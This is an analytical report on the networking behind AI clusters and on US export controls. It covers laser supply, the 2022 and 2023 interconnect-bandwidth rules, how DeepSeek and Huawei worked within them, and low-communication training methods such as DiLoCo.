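A transceiver needs a light source. Silicon can guide, split and modulate light, but it turns electricity into light very inefficiently, so laser makers use indium phosphide, a compound that emits light well. 许 (Xu), in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻*, a Chinese article on the shortage of the material, writes that even designs known as "silicon photonics" still need an indium phosphide laser.

AI clusters mostly use two kinds. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines the laser and the modulator, which imprints the data on the light, on a single chip. A continuous-wave laser only supplies a steady beam, and a separate silicon part does the modulating. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* gives estimates from the market research firm TrendForce:

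| Laser | Leading makers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| EML | Lumentum and Broadcom (US), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | About 72% |
| Continuous-wave | Broadcom (US), Sumitomo Electric (Japan), Coherent (US), LandMark/LuxNet (Taiwan) | About 74% of capacity |

This market is concentrated, and almost all of the leading companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Supply also fell well short of demand in 2026. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in July that the company ran five indium phosphide factories and still shipped over 30% less than customers wanted. Hurlston benefits when buyers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, but the shortage was real enough that Nvidia, Google and Meta reserved production in advance. *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained in late November.

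Small wafers limit how quickly manufacturers can expand. Their wafers are usually two to four inches across, while advanced silicon factories use twelve-inch wafers, which have nine times the area of four-inch ones. Coherent is moving to six-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of four-inch ones. TrendForce expected the industry to double its monthly capacity for both kinds of laser in 2026, to 50.7 million units, but demand has grown faster.

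Nvidia responded by investing in its suppliers. On 2 March 2026, Coherent (2026) announced that Nvidia would invest $2 billion in it, commit to buying billions of dollars' worth of products and receive rights to future capacity. Nvidia made a similar deal with Lumentum, also for $2 billion, according to Semiconductor Today's *NVIDIA announces strategic partnership with Lumentum to develop data-center optics* (2026). Part of the money will pay for factories in the United States.

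James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, writes that the two companies hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity. This fits poorly with TrendForce's estimates, which put Broadcom but not Coherent in the top three for the two kinds of laser combined. Nvidia has not cornered the market, and neither agreement is exclusive. But while lasers are scarce, competitors can't buy the units Nvidia has reserved, so the deals may determine which clusters are finished first.

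The United States and Japan could stop selling lasers to Chinese transceiver makers, but those companies put many of the lasers into modules for American data centres, so a ban would damage the clusters it was supposed to favour. Chinese laser makers such as Yuanjie would also gain customers. China has some power further up the supply chain too. It refines most of the world's indium, and in February 2025 it began to require export licences for indium phosphide. The American company AXT, one of the main suppliers of bare indium phosphide wafers, makes them in Beijing.

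Co-packaged optics may shift supply away from the Chinese transceiver makers. This design puts the parts that convert signals to light next to the switch chip, which removes the need for a separate transceiver at that end of the link. Nvidia says its version needs a quarter as many lasers per port, but its largest such Ethernet switch has 512 ports at 800 Gb/s, so clusters may well need more lasers overall. As co-packaged optics spreads, American switch companies will control more of the optical link, and they and their customers will depend less on Innolight and Eoptolink. That will take several product generations, because operators will keep using ordinary transceivers in their existing networks.

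### What a network control adds to a chip control

TSMC manufactures most of the important AI chips and network switch chips. It makes Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's AI chips and Google's TPUs, as well as the fastest switch chips from Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco. A government that can decide what TSMC may produce for a customer can withhold both kinds of chip with the same order.

A network control adds nothing if a buyer can't get AI chips, because the buyer has nothing to connect. It matters only if the buyer has found another way to get them, or is allowed to have them only for some purposes.

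Anyone who can smuggle the GPUs for a large cluster can probably smuggle the switches too. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each. A full-speed network for it needs five switch ports per GPU, or about 3,900 switches with 128 ports each. The servers are also larger than the switches, and governments watch them more closely. The same resellers may supply both.

High prices would not stop such a buyer either. IDC estimates worldwide spending on data-centre Ethernet switches at $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter to July. If the network makes up a tenth of a cluster's cost, paying double for smuggled network equipment raises the total by only 10%.

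A network control might do more against AI chips made outside TSMC, because a Chinese company that buys them is beyond the reach of an order to TSMC but may still want American switches. However, switch chips are easier to replace domestically than AI chips. Broadcom's first 25.6 Tb/s chip used TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has been able to make 7-nanometre chips since at least 2023. A country that can produce competitive AI chips can almost certainly produce adequate switch chips. It would have to use scarce factory capacity to make them, but only a small amount, since there is one switch for every 26 GPUs.

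TSMC does not make the lasers in transceivers, so a control on lasers and transceivers would not simply repeat the control on AI chips. But China has more power to retaliate here than in any other part of the network.

The strongest argument for a separate control on network equipment concerns buyers who own AI chips legally. A government might want a company to have enough chips to serve models to its users, but not want it to train a frontier model. Refusing to sell the switches that join racks might achieve this, at least in principle, whereas refusing to sell AI chips can't. With 72 GPUs in each rack, the company could still run most models inside single racks.

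The company would still need ordinary Ethernet to reach its users and its storage, and it can also send gradients over that network, as Google has already done. In the earlier example of two servers training a model with 10 billion parameters, an ordinary 100 Gb/s link would leave the chips idle about 29% of the time, and much less if the engineers overlapped the gradient exchange with computation. To stop that kind of training, a government would have to withhold the network that the company needs to serve its users.

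## What happened when the United States restricted interconnect

For about a year, the United States decided which AI chips could be sold to China without a licence partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips with slower links, and DeepSeek trained one of the best models of its time on 2,048 of them. The United States has never banned sales of cluster network equipment to China as a whole, so this episode is the closest thing to a real test of interconnect as a lever.

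### The 600 GB/s test

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted AI chips for China in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip that met two conditions needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse.

- *Computing.* Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second would reach this figure.
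- *Links.* It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. The rule added up traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections.

A fast chip with slow interconnect could still be exported freely. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300 on the computing test, but it has no NVLink, so its transfer rate fell far short of the 600 GB/s threshold.

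Nvidia's A100 barely met both conditions. It scores 4,992 on the computing test and has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, for a total of exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800, which computes just as fast but has only eight connections. A few months later, it did the same with the newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Computing score | NVLink, both directions | Restricted by the 2022 rule | Restricted by the 2023 rule |
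|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

Each chip also has a connection to the rest of its server, which adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800. Their totals of 464 and 528 GB/s were still under the limit.

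The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, so Nvidia could not comply by turning off the extra links in software that a customer could change. Nvidia said owners could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. The A800 and H800 are therefore a precedent for limiting how installed equipment is used, because the government set a limit on the transfer rate and the manufacturer built a lasting restriction into the chip to meet it.

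But the restriction applied to the scale-up network inside the server. The adapters that connect an H800 to the scale-out network could run at 400 Gb/s, the same as in an H100 cluster, and the rule set no limit on how many H800s an owner could connect.

Slower NVLink matters most for tensor parallelism. If eight chips combine 50 MB of partial results, each sends 87.5 MB under the ring formula. This takes about 0.19 milliseconds at the H100's nominal 450 GB/s in each direction and 0.44 milliseconds at the H800's 200 GB/s. It would take 1.75 milliseconds over a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand link. The H800's NVLink was therefore less than half as fast as the H100's, but still four times as fast as InfiniBand.

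Chinese buyers accepted the slower interconnect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped the test

A year after the first rule, the government removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion in its chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the press release for the October 2023 rules, announces the change and cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security.

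The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is more direct. The agency had learned that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It does not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but the description fits them well. (One reply to a commenter in the same document says that the agency is keeping the transfer-rate criterion. The new control text contradicts this, since it relies only on computing performance and density.)

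The 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a computing score of 4,800 or more, no matter how slow its links are. It therefore restricted the A800 and H800 immediately.

The agency added a test of performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores only 1,600 still needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily said the test was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer combines many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

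The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, well below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04, so all three would need a licence. The density test thus partly replaced the link test, by restricting small chips that would be worth combining instead of making chips hard to combine.

Nvidia then made the opposite compromise with the H20, which has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink but only about 15% of the H100's computing speed. Its score of 2,368 and density of 2.9 kept it just below the levels at which the 2023 rule required exporters to notify the government. A training run needs many more H20s than H100s, but each H20 has more link speed for every calculation it performs.

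Interconnect bandwidth briefly became a criterion for US export controls again in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia rather than publishing a threshold, and it began approving H20 licences within months.

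The latest published test for chip exports to China sets no limit on link speed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a computing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An exporter must declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must confirm it. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review with its full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, so the Commerce Department will consider allowing sales to China of a chip with more than twice the link speed of the H800, which it restricted in 2023.

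### Where switches and adapters stand in the law

The 2022 chip rule did not restrict network switch chips. They move data much faster than the rule's 600 GB/s threshold (Broadcom's 25.6 Tb/s chip carries 3,200 GB/s in each direction), but they are not built to do the arithmetic that the rule's computing test measures.

One commenter asked how exporters should classify a part for a router or switch that met the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the controls "were not intended to apply to telecommunications equipment". It would not classify a router or switch under Category 4, the part of the control list for computers, so the controls would not apply even to one that met the limits.

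The classification of a network product depends largely on its features.

| Product | Likely entry on the control list | Usual effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or adapter without encryption | 5A991, telecommunications | No licence |
| Switch or adapter with encryption | 5A992 or 5A002, information security | No licence for 5A992, and often an exception for 5A002 |
| Fast switch chip sold separately | Possibly 3A991.p, chips that transfer 150 GB/s or more | No licence |

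These entries do not distinguish between InfiniBand and Ethernet. An older entry, 4A003.g, comes closer to describing InfiniBand. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s, which is only 16 Gb/s. But it excludes ordinary network cards, and it belongs to Category 4, where the agency says it would not put a switch. Some doubt remains because the agency's reply did not mention InfiniBand by name. Mellanox had 80–85% of China's market for specialised network equipment in 2020, so the entry did not keep InfiniBand out.

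Two other kinds of control can reach network equipment indirectly.

The first restriction depends on the end use. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled products if they know that the product is for a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 petaflops at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The products include network equipment with encryption (5A002 and 5A992) and chips under 3A991, but not ordinary telecommunications equipment under 5A991. An exporter could therefore need no licence to supply an adapter for a small cluster, but almost certainly be refused one to supply the same adapter for a large cluster.

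An H800 performs about 67 trillion single-precision calculations per second, so it would take almost 3,000 of them to reach the supercomputer threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 would reach about two-thirds of it. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with a commenter that the rule does not cover equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network if that equipment plays no part in building or running the supercomputer. A seller who supplies the same model of switch for both purposes has to find out how each one will be used.

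The other control depends on the buyer. Organisations on the Entity List, a register of those the government considers a security risk, can receive products covered by American export law only under a licence. In October 2022 the government extended that law to more foreign-made goods supplied to 28 listed Chinese organisations, including the server maker Sugon and seven national supercomputing centres. It explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made elsewhere, so conventional controls would miss them. InfiniBand equipment, with its Israeli engineering and Taiwanese chips, is a good example.

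Recent rules have focused on AI chips and who can use them. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), government guidance in May 2026 confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced computing products even if they operate outside China. In November the government extended controls to remote access, after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that data centres in third countries should not offer a way around shipment restrictions.

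Under the November rule, the network connecting data centres can now affect whether an exporter needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with a total computing score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network as one system. Suppose a provider rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in each of two buildings. Each building is under the threshold on its own, but together they exceed it if the provider has linked them.

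This rule uses a network connection to decide how to count chips, and does not restrict the connection itself. It covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover switches and adapters without AI chips. Nvidia warns its investors that the government could restrict high-speed interconnect more generally, but the government has not done so.

### How DeepSeek worked with slower links

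DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a large model trained on chips with restricted links. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months on 2,048 H800s, and all stages of training together took 2.788 million GPU-hours.

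Each server held eight H800s joined by NVLink. It also had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand adapters, one for each GPU. In practice NVLink carried about 160 GB/s in each direction and InfiniBand about 50 GB/s, so data moved 3.2 times as fast inside a server as between servers.

The engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because the slower NVLink would have hurt its performance most. They divided the layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and spread each layer's experts across 64 GPUs in eight servers. The main difficulty then became the traffic between experts, much of which had to cross InfiniBand.

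DeepSeek reduced InfiniBand traffic by limiting how many servers each token's data must reach. Every expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, and the model sends each token to eight of them. If all eight were on different servers, the token's data would have to cross the network up to eight times. DeepSeek designed the router to choose experts on no more than four servers. The data crosses InfiniBand once per server, then travels over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. This halves the maximum InfiniBand traffic.

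Since NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token can use an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. Four servers would therefore allow about 13 experts with no extra communication time, and DeepSeek needed only eight. The American limit on NVLink hardly mattered for this part of the work, because the slower link was InfiniBand, which the limit did not affect.

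*Overlapping communication with computation.* Even with these savings, exchanging token data took about as long as the calculations, so GPUs that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's DualPipe method feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. The GPU calculates for one batch while the other's tokens are travelling, so nearly all the communication happens in the background. This takes some extra memory, because each GPU has to keep two copies of its share of the parameters.

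The engineers also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to manage communication, and wrote some of the code for this in a language close to the chip's own instructions. They sent token data to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved its size.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes a cheaper "multi-plane" design, in which each of a server's eight GPUs connects to a separate InfiniBand network with two layers of switches. With 64-port switches, each network can connect 2,048 GPUs, so the eight together could serve 16,384. They would need 768 switches, while a single three-layer network for the same number of GPUs would need 1,280.

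DeepSeek filled only an eighth of that capacity, which its engineers attribute to unspecified policy and regulatory constraints. The network had room for more GPUs, so something other than the speed or supply of links kept the cluster small.

### Did the limit fail?

If the aim was to stop Chinese companies from training strong models, the limit failed. Buyers got chips with full computing speed, and DeepSeek trained a model it reported to be comparable to the leading closed models of the time. The agency dropped the link test after a year, which supports this reading.

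The limit arguably also hampered DeepSeek. The company gave up one of the standard ways to divide a model, rewrote its communication software and designed the model's routing around the network. A company with weaker engineers might have got much less from the same chips. DeepSeek turned about 39–44% of its GPUs' theoretical speed into useful work, depending on the counting method, while Meta achieved 38–43% with full-speed H100s for Llama 3. If everything else had been equal, DeepSeek should have scored higher than Meta, because it measured its result against the H800's 16-bit speed but did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, at which the chip is twice as fast.

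The 20 processing units that handled communication were 15% of the total, so using them for calculation instead would have saved DeepSeek at most about 15% of its GPU-hours, or some 420,000. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes for renting an H800, that is about $840,000. This figure overstates the effect of the American limit, because the same units also handled InfiniBand traffic, which an H100 cluster would have had too. The engineers' time probably cost more, but DeepSeek published its methods and much of its code, so later users did not have to repeat that work.

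DeepSeek-V3's architecture also reduced the effect of the limit. Llama 3's largest model uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and its training took roughly 11 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's. Training such a model normally relies on tensor parallelism, so slower NVLink would have slowed it more. DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows that a company could choose a kind of large model that trained well under the limit, but not that every kind would have trained equally well.

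On balance, the limit hindered training modestly and did little to prevent it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. That is consistent with the company's network having seven-eighths of its capacity unused. However, the episode provides little evidence about the effect of a much stricter limit on the scale-out network, because the rule left InfiniBand at full speed. DeepSeek depended heavily on InfiniBand, with one adapter for every GPU in its cluster.

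### Huawei's larger groups of weaker chips

Huawei makes both AI chips and networks, and it has used its networks to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 180 million billion | 300 million billion |
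| Data each chip can send | 900 GB/s | About 390 GB/s |
| Power | About 145 kW | About 560 kW |

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the power and computing figures. By its estimates, the Huawei system does 1.7 times as much work as Nvidia's with 3.9 times the power, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much energy. The network is part of the reason, because Huawei has to connect 16 racks with optical fibre, while Nvidia can use copper inside a single rack. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical transceivers of 400 Gb/s each in the Huawei system, or 18 per chip. China makes most of the world's transceivers, so Huawei could get them in quantity.

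The links use Huawei's own protocol, UnifiedBus. An ordinary server uses different kinds of connection for the main processor, the AI chips and the network, and data has to pass from one kind to another. UnifiedBus uses the same protocol for all of them, so any processor or AI chip can read or write another's memory directly. Huawei's engineers reported that bandwidth between servers was less than 3% lower than within a server. Connections beyond the 384 chips use RoCE at 400 Gb/s per chip.

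In September 2025, Huawei announced that it would publish the specification for UnifiedBus 2.0 and described two larger systems. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, would connect 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, due a year later, would connect 15,488. Each Ascend 950 chip would have 2 TB/s of link bandwidth in both directions combined, about 2.5 times as much as the 910C and slightly more than a chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack. Huawei also planned to combine 64 Atlas 950 systems into a cluster of more than 520,000 chips.

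Chip production may be a tighter limit than the network. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, a cluster of 520,000 chips would use more than two and a half years of output. Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective, and other estimates were much higher, but even at several times that rate, a single cluster would use most of a year's output.

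There is better evidence of companies training large models on Huawei's older networks than on its newest ones. In 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. The eight chips in each server shared fast links, and RoCE at 200 Gb/s connected the servers. Huawei reported using over 50% of the chips' theoretical speed. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, it used about 6,000 chips and reached 30%. Huawei was reporting on its own products, but the lower second figure suggests that it was not publishing only flattering numbers. Its detailed paper on the newer CloudMatrix 384 measured how fast the system could serve DeepSeek's R1, a model that had already been trained.

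DeepSeek, an outside customer, had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slower links between chips and weaker software. The report does not separate these causes, so the failure can't be blamed on the network alone. The failure does show that high rated bandwidth is not enough to sustain a training run for weeks.

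### Sugon and the Ethernet builders

Sugon is the closest example of what happens when a buyer loses access to InfiniBand. The company's Nebulae supercomputer, the second fastest in the world in June 2010, used InfiniBand. The United States put Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019 and later expanded the range of foreign-made goods that Sugon could not buy without a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in 2022.

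In December 2025, Sugon showed a cluster of 10,240 AI chips connected by scaleFabric, a network that works much like InfiniBand. It has built-in RDMA and uses Chinese-designed adapters and switch chips. Sugon says the network runs at 400 Gb/s per port, with a delay under a microsecond at the adapter, and can scale to more than 100,000 chips. InfiniBand reached 400 Gb/s in 2022, so Sugon was about three years behind on speed.

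Sugon also says that scaleFabric costs 30% less than a conventional InfiniBand network and communicates more than twice as fast. The speed claim is hard to accept without knowing which generation of InfiniBand Sugon compared it with, since both networks now run at 400 Gb/s or more. These figures are also for equipment at a launch event, so they do not show how well a long training run performs on it.

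Six and a half years passed between the 2019 listing and the 2025 launch. Mellanox's competitors had told the European Commission that building a rival network would take at least three years. Sugon was not necessarily without a network during that time, because it could use Ethernet or older equipment, and the listing probably did not cover every foreign-made InfiniBand product.

Most large Chinese AI companies did not need a replacement. ByteDance reported in 2024 that it had trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs at 55% of their theoretical speed, using Ethernet switches with Broadcom's 25.6 Tb/s chips. That year, Alibaba described an Ethernet network that joined about 15,000 GPUs in one group, using switches with 51.2 Tb/s chips. China's competition ruling on Mellanox also required Nvidia to keep supplying InfiniBand. Although the United States limited their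 access to AI chips, these companies kept building clusters around American network chips.

### Did restrictions cause China's networks, or hasten them?

China was building fast networks well before the 2022 rule. The Tianhe-1A supercomputer, which led the world ranking in November 2010, used Chinese-designed links instead of InfiniBand. The United States did not add the university that built it to the Entity List until 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend training chip in October 2018, seven months before it was added to the same list, and by 2019 it was selling clusters of 1,024 of them. Companies that design AI chips also tend to design links for them without government pressure, as Google and Amazon did.

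American controls on chipmaking influenced what Chinese companies built, but the limit on link speed probably had little effect. Huawei's Eric Xu said in 2025 that sanctions kept the company from using TSMC, so its individual chips lagged Nvidia's and it relied on its experience in connecting equipment. A company that could buy the best chips would have little reason to spread one scale-up network over 16 racks and pay for the extra power. The limit on link speed lasted only a year, and Chinese buyers willingly ordered tens of thousands of the chips it allowed.

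Sugon's case is stronger evidence of causation. The company had used InfiniBand, lost reliable access to it and then produced a very similar interconnect. But China had been trying to replace imported supercomputer parts for years, so the listing more likely sped up the project than started it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions could give Chinese suppliers an opening. It said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself. In 2022, high-speed InfiniBand might have met that description. By the end of 2025, Huawei and Sugon had both shown their own networks, and a ban on American switches would have helped them find customers among Chinese companies still buying from Broadcom and Nvidia.

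## How far training can manage with less communication

A company that cannot get a fast network can look for another supplier, or it can train with methods that send less data. Ordinary data-parallel training averages gradients at every step. In low-communication training, groups of chips exchange updates rarely, in compressed form, or both. If these methods matched ordinary training at the largest scale, withholding fast links between groups would achieve little. So far, researchers have shown that the methods work well with a modest number of groups and models far smaller than those at the frontier.

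### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo ("Distributed Low-Communication"), which trains models in rounds (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, *DiLoCo*, 2023).

1. Every group of chips starts the round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the other groups.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change over the *H* steps.
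4. The groups average their changes.
5. An "outer optimiser" applies the average to the copy from the start of the round, and every group begins the next round with the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups lower it to 0.90 and 0.94. The reductions, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds momentum, a fraction of the changes from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further each time. Plain averaging performed poorly in the DiLoCo paper's tests.

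Each exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every *H* steps, so traffic between groups falls by a factor of *H*. In the earlier example of two servers joined by a 10 Gb/s link, the chips computed for four seconds and then sat idle for 16. With *H* = 100, they would compute for 400 seconds before each 16-second exchange, cutting their idle time from 80% to less than 4%.

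DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Each group of chips has to hold a whole copy, and if the model is large, the chips in a group still need fast links to split it among themselves.

### Smaller updates, sent a piece at a time

Plain DiLoCo sends all the changes in one burst while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three improvements.

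The researchers divided the model into fragments of a few layers and sent each fragment on its own schedule. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, this cuts the peak load on the link by a factor of eight, although the total amount of data stays the same. The groups kept training while a fragment was in transit and blended in the averaged version when it arrived. The researchers also sent each change as a 4-bit number instead of the usual 16-bit one. With *H* = 100, the total traffic fell by a factor of 400.

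In simulations, chips could spend 95% of their time computing with only 1–5 Gb/s between groups, while ordinary training needed 100–300 Gb/s. The bandwidth needed barely rose between models of 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, because the computing in each step grows faster than the amount of data to send.

SparseLoCo, a newer method that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026), compresses updates much further by sending only the largest changes. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 changes from each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each group keeps a record of what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.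 This record probably matters a good deal, since simply dropping the smaller changes hurt quality in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments.

### Quality in controlled experiments

The original DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 million to 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. OpenDiLoCo, an open-source reproduction, scaled the method to 1.1 billion parameters in 2024. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test, in which Google trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with up to eight groups.

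The table compares DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same amount of data. Loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Parameters | Groups | *H* | Data sent between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500 times less | Perplexity 1.8% lower |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 400 times less | Loss about the same |
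| Scaling-law study (2025) | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | About 100 times less | Loss 0.19% lower |
| Scaling-law study (2025) | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Over 100 times less | Loss 0.29% higher |

In the scaling-law study, traffic fell more than 30-fold because DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches of data and so needed fewer steps.

Exchanging updates less often reduces model quality somewhat. In the 2023 experiments, raising *H*, the number of training steps between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity 2.9% worse. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerated infrequent exchanges better, and concluded that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow.

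Their results support this for two groups but less clearly for four. With four groups, the penalty fell from 2% at 35 million parameters to about 0.3% at 2.4 billion. It stayed near that level at 4 billion (0.27%) and 10 billion (0.29%), based on the reported losses. One of their fitted curves implies that four groups should have beaten ordinary training by about 0.35% at 10 billion. The researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them, which may explain the shortfall.

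An operator could make up for these penalties with more computation. In the study's fit for ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to *N*^−0.095, where *N* is the number of parameters. Computation grows with *N*², because larger models are trained on more data. Making up for a 0.29% penalty would therefore take about 6% more computation. Eight groups had a penalty of 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size at which the study tested them, and making up for that would take about 25% more. A company with no other way to train would probably accept that increase.

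Adding many more groups is harder to justify. In the 2023 experiments, 64 groups did no better than 16, even though they processed four times as much data.

### Training over the internet

Several projects have trained models over the internet on servers owned by different people. Lidin and colleagues compare the largest of these models with models that other developers trained in single clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The computation column uses the standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per token.

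| Model | Network | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 (LLM360) | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

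INTELLECT-1, from 2024, used DiLoCo on up to 14 servers of eight H100s each, which exchanged updates every 100 steps (*H* = 100). The servers computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took more than eight minutes. Covenant-72B is about seven times as large and exchanged updates every 30 steps, but heavy compression cut the wait to 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

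Covenant-72B beat both cluster-trained models on MMLU and did somewhat worse on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two common-sense tests. Developers had better training data in 2026 than Meta had for Llama 2 in 2023, so the comparison may favor the newer model. The result is still good evidence that a 72-billion-parameter model can learn well from infrequent, heavily compressed updates. Consilience, which scored no better than guessing, used a different method that exchanges compressed updates at every step.

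Lidin and colleagues report that their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, but this is a poor measure of how much work the chips did. In each 20-minute window, a group processed 30 batches, each containing 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each B200 therefore averaged about 530 trillion calculations per second, or roughly a quarter of its theoretical speed, compared with 38–43% for Llama 3 on its RoCE cluster. Some groups may have finished early and waited for the window to close.

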